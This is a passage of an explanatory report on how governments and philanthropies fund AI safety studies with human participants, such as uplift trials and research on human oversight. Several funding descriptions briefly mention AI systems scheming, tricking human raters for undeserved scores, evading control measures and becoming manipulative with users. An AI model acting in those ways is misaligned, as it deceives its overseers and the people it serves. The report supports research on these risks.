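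The next round is a bigger worry for anyone hoping to build a career on this work. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first winners, it said applications would reopen that summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the same date. In March 2026, AISI still expected a summer opening, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expected to run further academic grant programmes.

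AISI gave no reason on that page. The delay affects every discipline, so it is not evidence that the institute has lost interest in cognitive science. It probably hurts newcomers most, because a psychologist who wants to study how people supervise AI has fewer funders to turn to than a machine learning group, which can apply to several other alignment funders. No successor call for oversight experiments seems to have opened by early December 2026.

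Canada has used public money for a different kind of behavioural research. The research organisation CIFAR, which runs the scientific programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, lists AI Safety Catalyst Projects funded by the federal government. One aims to improve the quality of public information and people's understanding of AI. Its team includes researchers from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Goodfire, along with the behavioural scientists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Rand was also a senior author of the British persuasion study in *Science*. The project addresses misinformation, so any participants would probably be people affected by AI, and it does little for the study of people who supervise AI.

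## Philanthropic and industry calls for studies with people

Private funders have called for studies with people more often than they are known to have funded them. Between November 2023 and early 2026, the AI Safety Fund, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science philanthropy) issued at least seven calls that allowed studies with human participants. Grants traceable to those calls, together with funding for Active Site's laboratory trial, put somewhere between $3 million and $5 million into such studies, mostly in biology and cybersecurity.

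### What the AI Safety Fund asked for

The AI Safety Fund chose its first grantees in spring 2024 by approaching researchers directly. It wanted new evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) records that twelve recipients shared $4 million. Two of them, SecureBio and the company Nemesys Insights, built tests for models. SecureBio wrote 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and Nemesys wrote about 1,000 prompts related to bacterial weapons.

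The second round was an open competition with three requests for proposals (RFPs). The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity most clearly invited experimenters to apply. It asked for "rigorous uplift studies" whose participants had relevant backgrounds and skills, and suggested comparing AI with ordinary software tools, internet access or coaching by an expert. Comparing AI with expert coaching is a good idea that the published trials have not used. An attacker who can hire an expert may gain little from a chatbot, and a trial that compares AI only with a search engine cannot show this.

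For phishing and other attacks that work by fooling people, the fund's cybersecurity call also sought evaluations "developed in partnership with experts from psychology and behavioral science". These evaluations would still measure what the model could do. Reviewers would look at a team's record in AI safety and cybersecurity, although the fund was open to newcomers with a promising project, especially if they had experienced advisers. A psychologist could therefore apply, but probably needed a security specialist on the team.

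The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity lists uplift studies under three headings: hiding weapon production from outside suppliers, using specialised biological design software, and obtaining dangerous viruses. In each case, the participants would represent possible misusers. The fund cited the RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024 as background but named no behavioural discipline.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents followed a month later and also covered ways to authenticate synthetic media. One of its many objectives was "enhancing human capabilities to maintain effective oversight of AI systems". Irving and Askell had written about this supervisory role in 2019. Either an experiment on human reviewers or better monitoring software would have fit the objective.

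The fund's terms made some studies impractical. It expected biosecurity and cybersecurity projects to cost between $350,000 and $600,000, capped agent projects at $500,000, and limited all projects to a year. Active Site's trial cost more than three times $600,000. At the same cost per participant, $600,000 would have paid for about 48 people. A cybersecurity study, which needs only computers, fits the budget much more easily.

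The fund also wanted projects to focus on deployed models. An uplift trial would therefore have measured the model together with its safeguards, as RAND's cyber trial did, unless a company granted special access. On ethics, the fund asked how applicants would handle dangerous findings and sensitive data. It mentioned informed consent from collaborators but not from participants, and did not ask for approval by an ethics board. Universities would normally require that approval anyway, but the omission suggests whoever drafted the calls was thinking mainly about tests of models.

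### Eleven grants

More than 100 teams applied to the AI Safety Fund and 11 received grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum awarded the grants in November 2025 and announced them on 11 December. The deadline for proposals was in January, so applicants waited about ten months. During that time the Meridian Institute, which had managed the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Such a delay may do little harm to a benchmark, but a team that has planned an experiment around particular models may have to redesign it.

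Judging by their titles, two of the projects compare people with and without AI, and both appear to be in cybersecurity. Morgan State University, in Baltimore, is comparing "human performance with and without AI tools" in cybersecurity operations. Nemesys Insights has an "ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study", where ICS presumably stands for industrial control systems, which run equipment in places such as power stations.

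The Nemesys participants probably represent attackers. Morgan State's may not, because "cybersecurity operations" often means the everyday work of defending a network, and the fund mentioned defenders as well as attackers in its call. If they represent defenders, the study is more like productivity research than a weapons trial.

The Forum has not published the size of individual awards. If both grants fell within the range given in the cybersecurity call, they totaled $0.7 million to $1.2 million, or 13% to 23% of the round. Some of the Nemesys grant also pays for a benchmark.

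The other nine titles describe work on AI systems. For example, Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biological risks, and FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for experimental design. Titles are weak evidence of whether a project involves human participants, since a benchmark project may recruit people to provide comparison scores. No title mentions phishing, and none of the biology titles mentions uplift, although the fund had invited work on both.

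Two projects on oversight also have titles that don't mention people as supervisors. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying oversight in networks of agents.

The fund may not make many more grants. The annual report gives its total size as $12 million, which would leave about $2.8 million before running costs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum intends to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped" projects that remove urgent bottlenecks, so a behavioural laboratory could hardly rely on the fund for several years of support.

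The largest study with people that the Frontier Model Forum is known to have supported was Active Site's trial, which it funded jointly with Sentinel Bio and outside the AI Safety Fund. The Forum said in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (June 2025) that the trial would help map misuse risks and design safeguards for models. It did not mention a competition. The trial's budget was more than a third of what the 11 winners of the second round received in total.

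### Open Philanthropy, from productivity to catastrophe

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy issued a call for benchmarks of AI agents together with a second call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. The second was the broadest invitation to study people that any private AI safety funder made in this period. Its examples included randomized controlled trials of whether language models make workers more productive, random-sample polls of the public, and long interviews with people using AI agents. Open Philanthropy was also interested in games in which players test their guesses about what a model can do.

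The participants would mostly have been workers and ordinary users. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn about them because experts disagreed about what language models would be able to do within a few years, and it thought the right policy depended on those capabilities. The call therefore had a safety purpose, but it did not address threats from misusers or any particular harm to participants.

Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it was more likely to reject proposals under its impacts call than under its benchmarks call, because it expected the impacts proposals to vary more in how well they served its priorities. Open Philanthropy reported that it closed the impacts call in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, while the benchmarks call led to $25 million.

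Two of the smaller awards are public. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, received $115,887 for surveys and interviews about how different groups use and view language models, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* (2024). Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. It also reports a grant of $266,805 to Carnegie Mellon University for a database of the ways people use language models. Another grant paid for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. None of the three grants paid for a randomised trial. The Rethink Priorities grant shows that a private AI safety funder has paid for research on ordinary users, though the amount was well below the AI Safety Fund's smallest planned award.

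By 2025 Open Philanthropy was concentrating on catastrophic risks. According to its announcement, it offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant for better capability evaluations, with a deadline of 1 April. The full call, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, mostly describes difficult benchmarks for AI agents, with human professionals and novices as possible sources of comparison scores. Open Philanthropy also wanted "standards and best practices for human uplift studies". It listed uplift trials with novices among the things needing "policy and/or planning work", but did not offer to pay for a trial.

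People familiar with such experiments contributed to the call, so unfamiliarity does not explain its caution. Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the Active Site trial, worked at Open Philanthropy and advised on the call, and Geoffrey Irving commented on drafts. The standards requested in the call were also needed. The most detailed set so far, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, came from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring scheme, rather than an established institute of trial methodology.

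Around the same time, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* divides the field into 21 areas, of which the closest to human-participant research is "Reward hacking of human oversight". This area covers when AI systems trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. An experiment with real raters would be a natural way to study this, but researchers could also use a language model as the rater. The area was not among the eight that Open Philanthropy marked as its favourites. Another area, "Black-box LLM psychology", concerns the psychology of models rather than people.

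Open Philanthropy described its list of 21 research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". That bias may explain the choice of areas better than any considered judgement that experiments on people are unimportant. Evaluators who know machine learning will find it easier to judge a proposal about a model's internals than one about why tired reviewers miss errors. Open Philanthropy did encourage newcomers to apply and expected to fund some projects outside the list, so psychologists could apply, but the text gave them little guidance.

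Two later calls could fund research with people. In *Request for proposals*, the forecasting team offered $100,000 to $1 million for AI tools that improve human reasoning, with applications open until at least 30 January 2026. Grantees would presumably have to test their tools on people to show they work. The biosecurity team expects to give away more than $100 million in 2026 to prevent engineered biological threats and improve the response to them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. Another trial on the scale of Active Site's would cost less than 2% of that sum.

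### Schmidt Sciences turns to supervisors

Schmidt Sciences began by funding tests of models. In February 2025 it chose 27 projects to share $10 million and described their aim as practical technical methods for testing and evaluation (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Computer science professors at the University of Illinois lead two of the projects (Adams, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, 2025).

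Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, gives people a larger role. One section covers "amplified oversight", meaning methods, such as debate, that let a weaker supervisor check a more capable AI system. Schmidt Sciences asks how "known human biases" interact with these methods and whether AI judges have similar biases. It also asks which methods still work when several evaluators make the same mistake, the problem UK AISI calls systematic human error.

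Elsewhere in the agenda, Schmidt Sciences wants to know when long conversations with real users lead models to become manipulative or seek approval. It is also looking for ways to preserve human agency and suggests measuring the "uplift" of a person and an AI working together.

The agenda draws on economics, law and control theory (the study of how to keep machines and other systems stable). It does not name psychology as a source, and the programme supports "technical research" by teams with technical expertise. Yet Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that it is likely to reject benchmarks without a credible argument for their construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for their own tests.

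The grants suit human studies fairly well. They run for one to three years, which leaves time for ethical approval and follow-up surveys, and range from less than $1 million to more than $5 million. Proposals were due on 17 May 2026. A separate pilot programme, described in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, focuses on detecting deceptive behaviour in models rather than on supervisors.

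### The calls side by side

The last column of the table lists spending on studies with people only where that spending can be traced to a call. Other grants may exist, especially under the two large Open Philanthropy calls of 2025.

| Call | Date | Size | Possible role of participants | Disciplines named | Traceable spending on studies with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, real-world impacts | November 2023 | No total set in advance | Workers and ordinary users | None in particular | At least $115,887 of $2 million |
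| AI Safety Fund, cybersecurity | November 2024 | $350,000 to $600,000 per project | Possible misusers and defenders | Psychology and behavioural science | Two grants, sizes unpublished |
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity | November 2024 | $350,000 to $600,000 per project | Possible misusers | No behavioural discipline | None |
| AI Safety Fund, AI agents | December 2024 | Up to $500,000 per project | Supervisors | No behavioural discipline | None |
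| Coefficient Giving, capability evaluations | Early 2025 | $200,000 to $5 million per grant | Possible misusers, yardstick for models | Statistics and metrology, the science of measurement | None |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Early 2025 | About $40 million in total | Supervisors, if the raters are human | Mainly machine learning | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Early 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Supervisors, users | Economics, law and control theory, as sources of ideas | Decisions due in summer 2026 |

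The $1.9 million laboratory trial, the two AI Safety Fund grants and the Rethink Priorities survey total between $2.7 million and $3.2 million. If all the money from the impacts call had gone to studies with people, the upper figure would be $5.1 million, about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy spent on benchmarks for AI agents through a single call.

### Who runs the trials

The two AI Safety Fund grants for human comparisons went to a university and a company. Four of the round's 11 winners were universities, and the rest were companies and independent research organisations. Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts from a similar mix of employers. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each in government, at an AI company and elsewhere.

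Some organisations now run uplift trials for others, as RAND did for UK AISI. Signature Science (2026), an American contractor, says it provides this service, and it designs tests of whether AI helps people in biological and chemical laboratories. Nemesys Insights seems to be another specialist, since the AI Safety Fund has paid it for a biological benchmark and then for an uplift study on a different threat.

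A funder worried about weapons has good reasons to hire a specialist. The work may require a secure laboratory, screening of participants and experience with dangerous information. It may also have to stay secret. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers involved did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons. Work that can't be published is a poor choice for a young academic psychologist, who needs publications to get a permanent job.

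But the field is still small. Ten of the 16 experts had worked on only one uplift study with a language model. Half the studies had no more than about 110 participants, and only three had over 1,000. Many specialist organisations may therefore be only slightly more experienced than a university group that has run large experiments on other subjects.

The AI Safety Fund accepted applications from universities, nonprofits and "for-profit mission-driven entities". Schmidt Sciences invites applications from universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofit research organisations, which seems to exclude commercial contractors and may favour academic departments.

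No behavioural scientist is confirmed to have won a first AI safety grant through these calls. Morgan State is the best candidate, but the Forum named only institutions, and a computer science department could easily run a study of cybersecurity staff. Good Ventures names the leaders of the survey and database projects but doesn't give their fields or say whether they had received AI safety funding before. Behavioural scientists may also join funded projects as employees of a specialist organisation or as junior partners. Half the teams in the interview study included social scientists, so lists of grantees probably understate how many take part.

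### Release decisions and the people who oversee AI

Funders have a practical reason to prefer studies of specific threats, because the results can inform decisions that AI companies have already committed to make. Several companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, which policy researchers call if-then commitments. No company has agreed on an equivalent threshold for loneliness. In the capability evaluations call, Coefficient Giving argued that these commitments depend on the quality of the tests behind them, and that the tests were not yet good enough. The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance on the point at which a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A trial with novices can help decide whether a model has reached that point.

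New laws add to the demand for evaluations. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that California and New York require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. Benchmarks also appeal to funders because others can reuse them, whereas a trial with people produces a single result about one set of models. Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were released, the British and American institutes tested them on two benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call.

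This last point also weakens the case for using uplift trials to guide release decisions. Hong and colleagues' published results could help a company set a threshold for later models, but they came too late to affect the release of the models in the trial.

The main drawback of concentrating on threats is that human oversight gets less attention. A company could measure a model's biological abilities perfectly and still rely on human reviewers who approve almost everything the model does. Schmidt Sciences gives some support for this concern when it says of amplified oversight that "most work here has been theoretical". It adds that models are now good enough for useful experiments, which it wants to fund, but it does not blame other funders for the gap.

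Open Philanthropy did seek research on oversight. Its eight favourite areas included tests of whether AI systems could get past the measures meant to control them, and it particularly wanted such tests of debate. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with support from Schmidt Sciences and others, also directs philanthropic money to oversight research. But researchers can do much of this work with AI models as the supervisors, and the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that AI judges are an unreliable substitute for human ones. The neglected question is whether people can supervise AI systems in the way these methods require.

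A shortage of money is not the most likely explanation, because debate experiments cost little beyond salaries. Even a modest grant could pay for a researcher and several experiments. Funders would first have to ask for these experiments explicitly and employ someone who can tell good proposals from bad ones.
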